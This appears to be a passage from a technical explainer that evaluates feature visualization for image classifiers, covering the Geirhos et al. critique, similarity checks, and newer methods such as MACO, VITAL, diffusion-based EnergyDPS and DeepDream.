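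The table's row about trained networks is a weaker answer than it seems to the objection that real networks are not arbitrary functions. A network belongs in that row if it has the lowest possible average error on *some* collection of data. The proof constructs one collection that makes the early function the best answer and another that makes the late function the best answer. InceptionV1, however, learned from a particular collection of labelled photographs, ImageNet. The theorem does not take into account a user's knowledge of that training data, and the proof does not establish that training on ImageNet could produce both functions.

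Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple and come in large families, so there is no obvious reason for training to avoid them. They add that finding out how often training produces them would require a detailed account of which networks training on real data tends to yield, and nobody has one. That leaves the question to observation, and the curve detectors provide mixed evidence. The optimized image of unit 379 was a good guide to the photographs that excited the unit strongly, but it didn't show that most curves excited the unit weakly or not at all.

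The theory also suggests that units closer to linear should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1, using earlier measurements of how well people could interpret each one. For each unit, they started activation maximization from each of the 20 photographs that activated it most and recorded how sharply the gradient changed direction from step to step. For a perfectly linear unit, the direction would not change.

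Units whose gradient turned less over the first few steps were somewhat easier for people to interpret (rank correlation −0.36). A second measure of linearity, how far the whole optimization path strayed from a straight line, had no relation to interpretability (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call this very preliminary evidence, which seems right because only one of the two measures correlated with interpretability, and only at the start of the path.

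The theorems can also be criticized for requiring predictions for every possible arrangement of pixels, since most arrangements look like static and errors on them matter little. But restricting the predictions to photographs helps only if we also know something about how real networks behave on photographs. If we treat the network as a black box, a large enough one could produce any activations on a given collection of photographs and still have the same optimized image.

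### Seeing more than one image

People rarely look at only one optimized image. *Feature Visualization* recommends several varied ones, along with photographs from the dataset. Geirhos and colleagues respond that their results extend to multiple images, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave very differently, even near those points.

Taken alone, that response would count against any test of a black box, since no finite set of observations can fully determine how one behaves. A classifier that labelled 50,000 test photographs correctly could in principle get every other photograph wrong. People still have good reason to trust test sets, because if the test photographs are a random sample, the error rate on them is a fair estimate of the error rate on other photographs from the same source. The images that excite a unit most are far from a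 random sample. Ten more of them would reveal little about how the unit responds to ordinary photographs, whereas even a few dozen random photographs would give a rough idea. This is a reason to prefer Gorton's practice of looking at photographs from ten levels of activation.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion using statistics in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. They treat activation maximization as a search for a single extreme point, and argue that an explanation of a feature should instead describe how requiring higher activations changes the distribution of natural images, including which kinds become more common and by how much.

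They also criticize the usual way of choosing photographs. A researcher who keeps every photograph above some activation threshold will tend to get many just above it, since very high activations are rare. A small change in the threshold can add or remove many examples and make the feature appear to mean something else. So photographs are a useful supplement to optimized images, but choosing only the highest-scoring ones has some of the same problems.

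### How InceptionV1 processes its own class images

Geirhos and colleagues tested the mechanism claim in a normal, unaltered network. They reasoned that if an optimized image explains how a network recognizes cats, the network should process it in much the same way as it processes photographs of cats. For example, if some units in the middle layers respond to paws, they should be active for both the photographs and the optimized image.

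They used the class units in InceptionV1's last layer, because there is no doubt about what these are supposed to detect. They picked ten of the 1,000 classes at random and made ten optimized images for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They took the photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which was not used in training, and left out any that the network misclassified. They then recorded the activations each image produced in 138 layers and sublayers.

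They compared two images in a given layer using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks each image's activations from lowest to highest and measures how well the two rankings agree. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they used a sample of pairs.

A raw correlation is hard to interpret, since any two photographs produce somewhat similar activations. The researchers therefore calculated three averages for each layer:

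- S_same, for two photographs of the same class
- S_diff, for two photographs of different classes
- S_opt, for a photograph and an optimized image of the same class

They put the last of these on a scale set by the other two:

scaled similarity = (S_opt − S_diff) / (S_same − S_diff)

The scaled similarity is 1 if the optimized cat resembles photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does. In an example with invented figures, two cat photographs correlate at 0.40, a cat photograph and a pizza photograph at 0.20, and a cat photograph and the optimized cat at 0.22. The scaled similarity is then (0.22 − 0.20) / (0.40 − 0.20), or 0.1.

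The scaled similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson's correlation gave the same result.

The late rise in similarity does little to support the images as explanations. The optimization raised a class score in the last layer, which the network computes from the activations just before it, so those activations had to become more like the ones the class normally produces. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that two images can produce similar activations in a late layer even if earlier layers process them differently. They would have accepted a difference in the earliest layers, where units respond to edges and simple textures. But similarity stayed low well into the middle of the network, where *Feature Visualization* describes units that respond to patterns and parts of objects. They conclude that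 feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

A reviewer asked whether the optimized images scored badly only because they are unlike anything in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis with baselines from two other collections of photographs, ImageNet-V2 and NINCO. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard classifiers' accuracy on it is roughly 10–15% lower. NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object still produced much more similar activations than a photograph and an optimized image did, except in the last few layers.

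So mild unfamiliarity does not explain the result. The researchers acknowledge that extreme unfamiliarity still might, since an optimized image is much stranger than an unfamiliar photograph. That would explain why the network processes optimized images differently, but it would not make them a better guide to how it processes photographs.

### What the similarity score counts

The score could make optimized images look worse than they are, partly because it compares activations position by position. The largest layer compared has 802,816 values because it applies the same 64 filters at every point of a grid. A dog's ear in the corner of an image therefore activates different neurons from a dog's ear in the centre, even though those neurons share a filter. The dog's position varies in photographs too, but photographers tend to put it near the middle, while optimized images often have pieces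 of dog all over them. Adding up each channel's activations across positions before comparing would show how much of the gap comes from the layout.

The score also gives every neuron in a layer the same importance, whether or not it affects the class score. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) describes why this matters in another context. Bird photographs often contain grass, so many of them activate channels that respond to grass, although grass should be irrelevant to a unit that detects beaks. Two bird photographs can resemble each other partly because of the grass. An optimized image then gets a lower score for leaving out grass that the unit ignores, even though *Feature Visualization* recommends optimization because it separates causes from things that accompany them.

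Geirhos and colleagues also give an example of the opposite error. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds to the grass, not the cows. An optimized image of realistic cows on grass would pass the check but mislead anyone who took the unit for a cow detector. They therefore describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy method. The bird example suggests that it may not be strictly necessary either.

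These problems probably do not explain the whole result. If the optimized image of a dog excited most of the units that respond to muzzles, ears and fur in dog photographs, it should resemble those photographs in the middle layers at least slightly more than a pizza does, even with a messy layout and no background. The finding is good evidence that, for these classes, the network processes optimized images differently from photographs. It is weaker evidence about any particular feature, because a few important units could respond the same way to both kinds of image while thousands of others differ, and those few would barely affect a correlation over the whole layer.

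The result also covers only one network, one method and the units of one layer. Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might behave differently. The class units they tested lie at the end of the network, so an optimized image has the most layers through which to take an unusual route. Curve detectors are much closer to the input, so the low scores for class images don't overturn the evidence from the curve detectors' weights, nor does the success with curves show that class images are reliable. The check is harder to apply to a unit in the middle of the network, because no labelled class supplies the photographs for comparison. A researcher would have to use photographs that excite the unit, and decide how many to include.

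### Newer methods and the check

Geirhos and colleagues asked anyone who proposes a new visualization method to run the similarity check on it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) ran it on a larger scale than the original study, with 50 classes of InceptionV1 and 1,751 photographs. It also confirmed the original finding, since conventional optimized images again had low correlations with photographs through most of the layers.

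Feature accentuation starts from a photograph and exaggerates whatever in it excites a chosen unit. Its images did much better. On average, they resembled the photographs of their class even more than those photographs resembled one another, so the researchers call them "super-natural". To keep the comparison fair, the researchers excluded each image's similarity to the photograph it started from.

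However, the good score is partly built in, because the method optimizes for something close to what the check measures. It subtracts a penalty from the unit's activation, and the penalty grows as the image's activations in an early layer, mixed3a, move away from those of the original photograph. When the researchers set the penalty to zero, the images drifted towards ordinary feature visualizations and their scores fell, so starting from a photograph was not enough. With a very strong penalty, the similarity was excellent in early layers but declined in later ones, and an intermediate setting worked best.

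The score in later layers is more informative because the penalty does not apply to them directly. It shows that an image can strongly activate a class unit and still produce activations typical of the class throughout the network. This is evidence against the idea that activation maximization must always produce unnatural intermediate activations. But *Feature Accentuation* cautions that realistic images are not automatically good explanations. The penalty discourages departures from the original photograph, which may be needed to reveal that a network relies on something it shouldn't.

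The same difficulty applies to VITAL, which makes an image by matching its activations in several layers to those of real photographs. Görgün and colleagues report a comparison that resembles the check but covers only the layer before the output. They plotted that layer's activations for images of five dog breeds on a two-dimensional map. Photographs of each breed formed a cluster, and VITAL's images fell in the middle of the right clusters. Images made with the 2017 recipe all fell on a single point, away from all the photographs.

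Maps of this kind distort distances, so the plot is only suggestive, but it raises doubt about whether the late rise in similarity that Geirhos and colleagues saw in InceptionV1 occurs in every network. VITAL's own images should do well on any test of whether their activations resemble those of photographs, because the method copies the activations of photographs. Independent evidence would have to come from a test that VITAL does not optimize for, such as whether people who see the images can predict how the unit will respond.

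### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its accuracy hardly changes. They therefore advise against relying on the visualizations to audit a network that someone else trained, as a regulator might.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues give milder advice to researchers who trust the network's origin. They describe feature visualization as a useful tool, and on their conference poster they recommend it for exploration and generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They also advise combining it with photographs and other methods, but warn that even the combination may not be reliable. For the longer term, they suggest building networks with a more constrained structure, so that a user would know enough about each unit for its strongest-activating image to be informative.

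This is closer to the position of the method's developers than the dispute might suggest, since they also recommended combining the images with other tools. In practice, the two sides disagree about what a researcher may conclude before doing further work. The curve detector researchers counted an optimized image and some photographs as strong evidence, but for Geirhos and colleagues the image provides only a hypothesis to test.

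Their advice is sound even for someone who doubts that we can learn much about real networks from the theorems, because testing a suggestion often takes little work. Carter and colleagues needed only one altered photograph of a whale to test their idea about baseballs and sharks, and the test would have been just as good if the idea had been a guess.

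## The case that better constraints make the images faithful

Even if InceptionV1 processes optimized images differently from photographs, restricting the search to natural-looking images might fix the method. A classifier learns its weights from photographs, so its responses to very different pictures may be accidents that never affect how it classifies ordinary ones. If so, the network should process the images from a restricted search much as it processes photographs. *Feature Accentuation* gives this idea some support, since its images stay close to a real photograph and produce fairly ordinary activations throughout InceptionV1.

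A better constraint could keep adversarial patterns out of a picture, making it easier to interpret correctly. But it can't remove the limits that the theorems describe, because knowing which natural image activates a unit most reveals little about how the unit responds to other images. Most researchers have still searched for the maximum and changed only the constraint, though Zhou and colleagues replace the maximum too.

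### Image generators

The strongest early prior was a second neural network. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator, which turns a list of numbers called a code into a picture. It was trained to reconstruct photographs from the activations they produce in one layer of CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier. The training rewarded pictures that matched the original photograph, produced similar activations, and were classified as real by another network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones.

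To visualize a unit, the program searches for the best code instead of the best pixels:

ŷ = arg max [h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

Here y is the code, G(y) is the picture the generator produces from it, and h is the unit's activation. The last term is a small penalty on large codes, with λ = 0.005. The gradient runs from the unit back through the picture and the generator to the code, so the search can only reach pictures the generator can produce.

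The images looked far more like photographs than earlier optimized images did. But Nguyen and colleagues judged them by eye, and chose the penalty, learning rate and number of steps that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognizable it was. Their evidence is therefore mostly about how plausible the images look, although they also checked the generator's influence by visualizing networks trained on scrambled, recoloured and blurred photographs.

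The picture for the "lawn mower" unit contained grass, which Nguyen and colleagues took as a sign that the unit had learned to use grass as context. But a generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns might add grass even if the unit did not respond to it.

The pictures were best when the network under study shared CaffeNet's architecture. They were worse for InceptionV1 and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet, though their greater depth may also have made the optimization harder. If one network's pictures look clearer than another's, the generator may be the reason.

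### Fixing the strength of each wave

Later researchers looked for priors too simple to produce an object by themselves. Fel, Boissin and colleagues wanted one that would work on newer networks, where the 2017 recipe often fails (*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, 2023). They used that recipe to make images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a grid of patches. The images had much more of their energy in fine ripples than photographs do. Older networks such as VGG did not have this problem.

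Their method, MACO, stores the picture as waves, as the 2017 recipe does, but separates two properties of each wave. The magnitude, r, is the wave's strength. The phase, φ, determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average in ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases:

φ* = arg max E[f(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))]

As before, F⁻¹ turns the waves into pixels, τ is a random transformation, f is the unit's activation, and E is the average over the transformations. The program can line up the crests of many waves to make an edge, but it can't make the ripples stronger. Fel and colleagues let the phases vary because people recognize objects mainly from phase. MACO needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise, while the 2017 recipe used ten in their comparison.

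MACO's constraint on magnitudes contains no information about objects such as dogs or lawns, so it can't add them to an image. But it prevents MACO from drawing a picture covered in fine, regular stripes, even for a unit that detects them, because such a picture would need far more energy at one frequency than the average photograph has. *Feature Accentuation* also tried MACO starting from a photograph and keeping that photograph's own magnitudes. The results were slightly noisier and had less contrast than those from ordinary Fourier optimization, probably because the method was over-constrained.

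MACO did better than the 2017 recipe on three automatic scores. For the vision transformer, the distance between an optimized image and photographs of its class, measured in a network's intermediate layers, fell from 1,817 to 1,097. FID, which compares whole collections of images, improved less, from 258 to 242. Other classifiers also recognized MACO's images more often. ConvNeXt, for example, recognized 84% of them, against 55% for the older recipe.

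The distance and FID scores measure realism. The transfer score might penalize a faithful image. If a network relied on a quirk that no other network shared, the other networks would not recognize an accurate picture of it.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the images help people predict what activates a class unit. They showed 174 people two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and asked which copy would activate the unit more. People who had first seen MACO's images for the unit chose correctly more often than people who had seen images from the 2017 recipe, who did not do significantly better than people who had seen none. This is better evidence than the automatic scores. But the experiment tested only class units, so someone who recognized a shark in the optimized image could do well just by choosing the copy in which the shark was easier to see.

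### Matching the activations of photographs

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, makes an image that produces activations similar to those of about 50 photographs in several layers, rather than maximizing a unit's activation. For each channel, it sorts each photograph's activations at all positions from highest to lowest, then averages the sorted lists. It then changes the image to reduce the squared difference between the image's own sorted list and the average one.

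Suppose a channel has four positions, and its activations, sorted from highest to lowest, average 9, 4, 1, 0 across photographs of dogs. An image with a dog's ear in every position might score 9, 9, 9, 9. Activation maximization would favour that image, but VITAL penalizes it because photographs of dogs don't contain ears everywhere. The sorted lists leave out position, as the Gram matrix does in style transfer. The matching technique also comes from style transfer research.

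To visualize a class, VITAL compares the generated image with random photographs of that class, by default only at layers before the output. The objective therefore doesn't include the class unit's weights. A dog's legs could appear in the image because they appear in the photographs, even if they had no effect on the unit.

For a unit inside the network, Görgün and colleagues use small patches of photographs that activate it strongly. They also multiply each earlier activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit, which reduces the influence of irrelevant background. When they tried the same weighting on a class unit for a mushroom, the agaric, the image showed only the cap and its colouring, without the stem. They describe a trade-off in which a whole mushroom is easier for people to understand, but the partial one is more faithful to how the network classifies.

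ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's default class images to the right class, compared with 29% of MACO's and 21% of the 2017 recipe's. Images from the older methods can be misclassified because those methods maximize one class's raw score and do nothing to stop other classes' scores from rising. For example, ResNet50 classified one of MACO's images of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" in second place. CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, recognized 67% of VITAL's images, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs.

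The results for units inside ResNet50 are more surprising. Görgün and colleagues compared the images for 90 units with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. Based on their figures, a VITAL image had about a 56% chance of exciting the unit more than one of those photographs did. The chance was 31% for the 2017 recipe and 26% for MACO, although both were designed only to excite the unit. Images made by maximization were therefore often not superstimuli.

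In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images also got higher ratings for how well they matched a class name or a unit's most activating photographs. When people described the class images in their own words, their descriptions of VITAL's images were closer to the correct label. These ratings are evidence that the images look plausible, and the comparison with photographs favours VITAL because it works by copying the photographs' activations.

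Another experiment shows how much the images depend on the choice of photographs. Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class to the set. CLIP recognized only 47% of the resulting images, but ResNet50 still classified 99.9% of them correctly, so its accuracy did not reflect that the images had become worse pictures of the class.

### Searching for a text prompt

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. It can make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. In some models, a text prompt determines what appears. Two recent methods use such a model as the prior and search for a prompt whose pictures activate a chosen unit.

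DiffExplainer (Pennisi et al., 2025) adjusts the numbers that represent the words in the prompt, so the result need not correspond to any real words. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) chooses actual words. BERT, a language model, fills the blanks in a fixed sentence, and a diffusion model draws a picture from the completed sentence. The gradient runs from the unit back through the picture and the diffusion model to a set of adjustable numbers that influence BERT's choice. This gradient was too weak on its own, so *DEXTER* also records which words have gone with high activations and trains BERT's input to favour them. Another model then describes what the pictures have in common and what biases they suggest.

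Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 people to compare pictures from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with heat maps that marked the important regions of real photographs. People more often saw similar meaning or context in DEXTER's pictures, and similar shape, texture or colour in DiffExplainer's. Overall, they found some similarity more often with DEXTER. Because the heat maps contain some information about the network, this comparison is closer to a test of faithfulness than a rating of realism would be, but it still relies on people's impressions of what looks alike.

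Both methods can only produce pictures that the diffusion model would draw for some prompt. That may be enough for a class such as "Irish setter", but it seriously limits them when a unit responds to a texture with no name. Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on one such internal feature, and its best picture reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. This was a single feature, but it shows that a natural-looking picture can fail even the excitation test.

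### From one image to a distribution

Zhou and colleagues state their distributional idea as an optimization problem: the unit has to be more active on average, while the population of natural images changes as little as possible. In symbols, they look for the distribution q that

minimizes KL(q‖p), provided that the average of s(x) over q is at least m

Here x is an image, p(x) is its probability among natural images, and q(x) is its probability in the new distribution. The unit's activation is s(x), and m is the average activation the researcher requires. KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when images that are rare under p are common under q.

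The solution is

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z(β)

The formula multiplies each image's natural probability by a factor that grows with its activation. The number β, which is zero or more, sets how fast the factor grows. Z(β) is the average of exp(βs(x)) over natural images, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The table applies the formula to an invented collection with three kinds of photograph. Its last two columns show each kind's share for two values of β.

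| Photograph | Activation | Natural share | Share at β = 2.3 | Share at β = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dog | 0 | 90% | 32% | 1% |
| Dog in the distance | 1 | 9% | 32% | 8% |
| Close-up of a dog's face | 2 | 1% | 36% | 91% |
| Average activation | | 0.11 | 1.04 | 1.90 |

The average activation rises steadily with β, so a researcher who has chosen m can find the matching β by trial. A larger β also moves the distribution further from that of natural images. At β = 0 the images are ordinary. As β grows without limit, only images with the highest activation remain, which is the aim of activation maximization.

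To see why the formula gives the closest distribution, write q_β for its result. For any other candidate q,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β × (average activation under q) − log Z(β)

The first term on the right is never negative, and an allowed distribution must have an average activation of at least m, so its divergence is at least βm − log Z(β). When q_β has an average activation of m, its divergence equals this bound, so no allowed distribution is closer to the distribution of natural images.

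The formula also spreads activations out more than retrieving the top k photographs does. In that method, the kth photograph's activation acts as a threshold, and many of the others fall just above it. Suppose a unit's activations follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Photographs above a threshold of 2.7 have an average activation of about 3, but 61% of them lie between 2.7 and 3. With β = 3, the formula shifts the whole bell curve up to the same average, and only 12% of the images fall in that range. It produces more images with very high activations, as well as images with moderate activations that the threshold would exclude.

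### Drawing images from the formula

Nobody can write down p(x) for photographs, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model as a stand-in. Their procedure, EnergyDPS, starts from noise and repeats these steps:

1. The diffusion model estimates the clean picture x̂₀ hidden in the current noisy picture xᵢ.
2. The program removes a little noise in the usual way, which gives x′ᵢ₋₁.
3. It runs x̂₀ through the network under study and computes how changes to xᵢ would affect the unit's activation.
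4. It moves the picture in the direction that raises the activation: xᵢ₋₁ = x′ᵢ₋₁ + ζᵢβ ∂s(x̂₀)/∂xᵢ

The number ζᵢ sets the step size. Without the last two steps, the program would draw an ordinary picture from the diffusion model. There is no text prompt, so the unit can influence details that nobody could put into words.

The match with the formula is only approximate. Zhou and colleagues prove that a diffusion process can draw exactly from q, but at every noise level the process needs a correction that nobody can compute in general. EnergyDPS instead uses the activation of the estimated clean image. In the experiments on a real network, the program also stopped pushing the activation higher whenever it exceeded a cap, which the formula does not include. The experiments don't measure how far the resulting images are from the formula's distribution.

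### What the tests measured

Zhou and colleagues first compared the formula with a threshold in a toy problem, where the "images" are points on a plane in four clusters and the activation depends on a point's direction from the centre. They set both methods to the same average activation. Distances in the table are measured by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of points.

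| Average activation | Distance from natural, threshold | Distance from natural, formula | Shift after a small rise in the target, threshold | Shift after a small rise in the target, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.203 | 0.150 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.418 | 0.314 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.620 | 0.510 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

The formula stayed closer to the natural distribution and changed less when the target rose by 0.08. The mathematics nearly guarantees the first advantage, so the toy problem illustrates the derivation more than it tests it. In another toy comparison, EnergyDPS stayed closer to the natural distribution than optimization with a regularizer did. But that regularizer only favored points higher on the page, so its poor result is little evidence about a prior such as MACO's.

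The main experiment used DINOv3, a recent image model that learned without labels. Zhou and colleagues trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder on one of its middle layers and made images for 100 randomly chosen features with high activations. They tuned each method so that its images activated a feature about as strongly as the four photographs that activated it most.

| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Mean human rating (1–4) |
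|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 2.02 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.79 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.88 |

QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of picture quality, and neither uses information about DINOv3. EnergyDPS was clearly better on QualiCLIP but only level with DiffExplainer on NRQM. In a later layer, EnergyDPS and MACO had almost the same QualiCLIP score (0.428 and 0.427), but EnergyDPS scored much higher on NRQM.

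Four people rated how clearly sets of four images showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had made them. The table averages all four people's ratings, but the averages in the paper's main results match an average of only three. All four people rated EnergyDPS above MACO, though by very different amounts. One person's ratings averaged 2.90 for EnergyDPS and 2.77 for MACO, while another's averaged 3.57 and 1.02. Two AI models also rated EnergyDPS highest. The raters' descriptions of its images agreed slightly more than their descriptions of the other images.

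None of these scores shows that EnergyDPS is more faithful. Zhou and colleagues define faithfulness as reaching a high activation, which is the excitation claim, and they deliberately matched the methods on it. The other scores measure how good the pictures look and whether people see the same thing in them. If the diffusion model tends to turn vertical bright patches into candles, six raters could agree that a set of pictures shows candles even though the feature responds only to such a patch.

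The distributional idea can still show how a unit's preferred inputs change with its activation, an advantage that these scores don't measure. For one DINOv3 feature, images with lower activations contained green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court. At higher activations, a tennis ball appeared and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the strongest images might call the feature a ball detector and be surprised when an empty court activated it. This is a single example, but a more natural-looking maximum could not have shown this change.

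### Changing the network instead

Another remedy leaves the search alone and trains the network differently. Suppose a neuron looks at 150,000 pixel values, with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 on each. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight would be almost invisible on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, but it would raise the neuron's weighted sum by 15. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to changes like this. It looks for the weights θ that solve

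min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of error(θ, x + δ)]

For each training photograph x, the program finds the change δ, no larger than a small limit ε, that increases the error most. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered photograph.

Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) that this training acts as a prior on the features a network learns. In their robust networks, plain gradient ascent produced recognizable patterns without the usual constraints. When they started from noise and adjusted the image to match a photograph's activations in a late layer, the result resembled the photograph. With ordinary networks, the same procedure matched the activations but produced images that looked nothing like the photograph. In the same year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used a single robust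 classifier to generate images and fill in missing parts of photographs.

This approach avoids the main drawback of a generator because no second model contributes to the picture. However, the picture is evidence only about the robust network, so it can't help explain an ordinary classifier already in use, even one trained on the same photographs. Developers may not want to replace that classifier with a robust one, since robust training tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. Even when the pictures are recognizable, people may not be able to predict what a robust network's units will do, and researchers have since tested this with volunteers.

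### What a stronger prior costs

Constraints that make an image more natural usually reduce the activation it can reach. Fel and colleagues measured this on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, by removing parts of MACO. With random cropping and added noise, the average class score was 5.1 and the images' distance from photographs was 618. Without the cropping, the score rose to 8.2 and the distance to 680. When they removed the noise too, the score reached 11.7 and the distance 707.

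A better method can improve both figures at once. On the same network, the 2017 recipe scored 3.2, lower than MACO, and its images were further from photographs, at a distance of 673. So some constraints reduce activation without making images much more natural, and researchers can still find better ones. But EnergyDPS still trades naturalness for activation. As Zhou and colleagues raised the average activation of one feature from 6 to 16, a measure of the difference between its images and the diffusion model's ordinary output rose from 30 to 65, compared with 0.3 between two ordinary sets of images.

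A strong prior also affects what appears in the picture, even when the activation is high. In the formula, all images with the same activation get the same factor, exp(βs(x)), so the prior alone determines which of them are more likely. If a unit responds only to fur, a prior trained on photographs will usually put the fur on a whole animal. The picture will look better than a patch of fur, but a viewer will be more likely to misjudge what the unit responds to.

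Zhou and colleagues showed a similar effect by adding a second objective to EnergyDPS. While making images for one DINOv3 feature, they also rewarded a match with a text description of a great white shark. As the match improved, the content of the images changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. They present this as a reason not to mix outside goals into an explanation. It also shows that many different pictures can excite a feature about equally, so the prior can greatly affect which of them the method produces. The choice of diffusion model matters too, since one trained only on faces gave images with lower QualiCLIP scores.

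A prior can also hide something that the network uses. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image might have to depart from the frequencies of natural photographs to reveal a spurious feature, and Zhou and colleagues say that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model. Adversarial patterns are the clearest example, because a network's sensitivity to them is part of what it computes. Someone investigating why a classifier fails on manipulated photographs would need to see the patterns that these priors remove.

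## How much of an image comes from the prior, the architecture and the starting picture

A strong prior can determine what appears in an optimized image, and the architecture, the starting picture and the search settings also affect it. Anyone who treats the image as evidence about a network therefore has to know which parts come from the trained weights. Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote that when DeepDream starts from random noise, the image is "purely the result of the neural network". DeepDream is a good test of that claim because it uses no image generator and Google published the code.

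### How DeepDream works

Google's code notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, applies DeepDream to a photograph of the sky 1,024 pixels wide, using InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet. The user chooses a layer, by default one near the middle of the network. The program then:

1. makes three smaller copies of the photograph, each smaller than the last by a factor of 1.4, and starts with the smallest, which is about 370 pixels wide
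2. shifts the picture by a random distance of up to 32 pixels in each direction
3. runs the picture through the network and calculates how a change to each pixel would affect the sum of the layer's squared activations
4. changes the pixels in the direction that increases this sum, by an average of 1.5 brightness levels out of 255, and shifts the picture back
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has taken ten steps at this size
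6. enlarges the detail it has added, puts it on the next larger copy, and continues from step 2 until it has finished the full-sized photograph

The random shifts, called jitter, suppress fine patterns that line up with the network's grid, as they do in the 2017 recipe. Resizing the image has a more visible effect. A unit responds to patterns of roughly fixed size in pixels, so a dog's face that forms on the smallest copy ends up almost three times as wide in the final picture. Smaller faces and finer detail appear at the later sizes. The mixture of large and small creatures in a DeepDream image therefore depends heavily on the program's schedule of image sizes.

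Squaring the activations makes the program reinforce whatever is already active. Write aᵢ for the activation of neuron i in the chosen layer and x for the picture. The program follows the gradient

∂/∂x (½ Σᵢ aᵢ²) = Σᵢ aᵢ ∂aᵢ/∂x

so each neuron's own gradient counts in proportion to its current activation. (The notebook calls the objective the layer's L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. It increases in the same direction, and the program fixes the size of each step anyway.)

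Suppose a cloud gives a bird neuron an activation of 3 and a tower neuron an activation of 1, and the two neurons depend on different pixels in equally simple ways. If each step raises both activations by 10%, they reach about 7.8 and 2.6 after ten steps. Maximizing the plain sum would instead raise both by the same amount, for example to 6 and 4. In a real network the two neurons share many pixels, and where raising one activation would lower the other, the changes mostly favour the bird neuron. A neuron with an activation of zero has no influence until changes elsewhere in the picture activate it.

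### Why the pictures fill with dogs

DeepDream became known for dogs and mixed animals, such as the "puppy slugs" that the artist Kogan lists in *Deepdream prototypes* (2015). Mordvintsev and colleagues attribute the animals to the training data. About 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are animals, and more than 100 of those are dog breeds.

A network that must distinguish so many dog breeds probably needs many units for muzzles, ears and fur, and DeepDream adds their contributions together. If a dark patch in a cloud activates ten such units at 1 each and a single tower unit at 4, the dog units can outweigh the tower unit by 10 to 4, provided that similar changes to the image increase their activations. This explanation is plausible, but Google's posts do not test it by retraining the network without dogs.

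*DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) shows a picture made with a network that researchers at MIT had trained on photographs of places. The earlier post includes pictures that the same network produced from noise, and these are full of architectural patterns instead of animals. The network has the same architecture as InceptionV1, which suggests that the difference comes from the training data. However, the posts present these pictures as examples, not as a controlled experiment.

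*Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) makes a cleaner comparison. It applies activation maximization to two architectures trained separately on Caltech101 (photographs of everyday objects and animals) and Flowers102 (photographs of flowers). The images for Caltech101's class units resembled cougar faces, motorbikes and saxophones, while the networks trained on flowers produced leaves and petals. This happened even in an architecture with spatial filters fixed in advance, where training could only change how the network combined their outputs. Because both datasets were tested with the same architectures and visualization method, neither can explain why one network's images contain saxophones and the other's contain water lilies.

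Training can also leave traces unrelated to the classes. Fel and colleagues noticed phantom objects in the optimized images of a vision transformer and took them as a sign that the network ignores hue. They suggest that it learned to do so because developers often alter the colours of training photographs at random, but they did not compare it with a network trained on unaltered colours.

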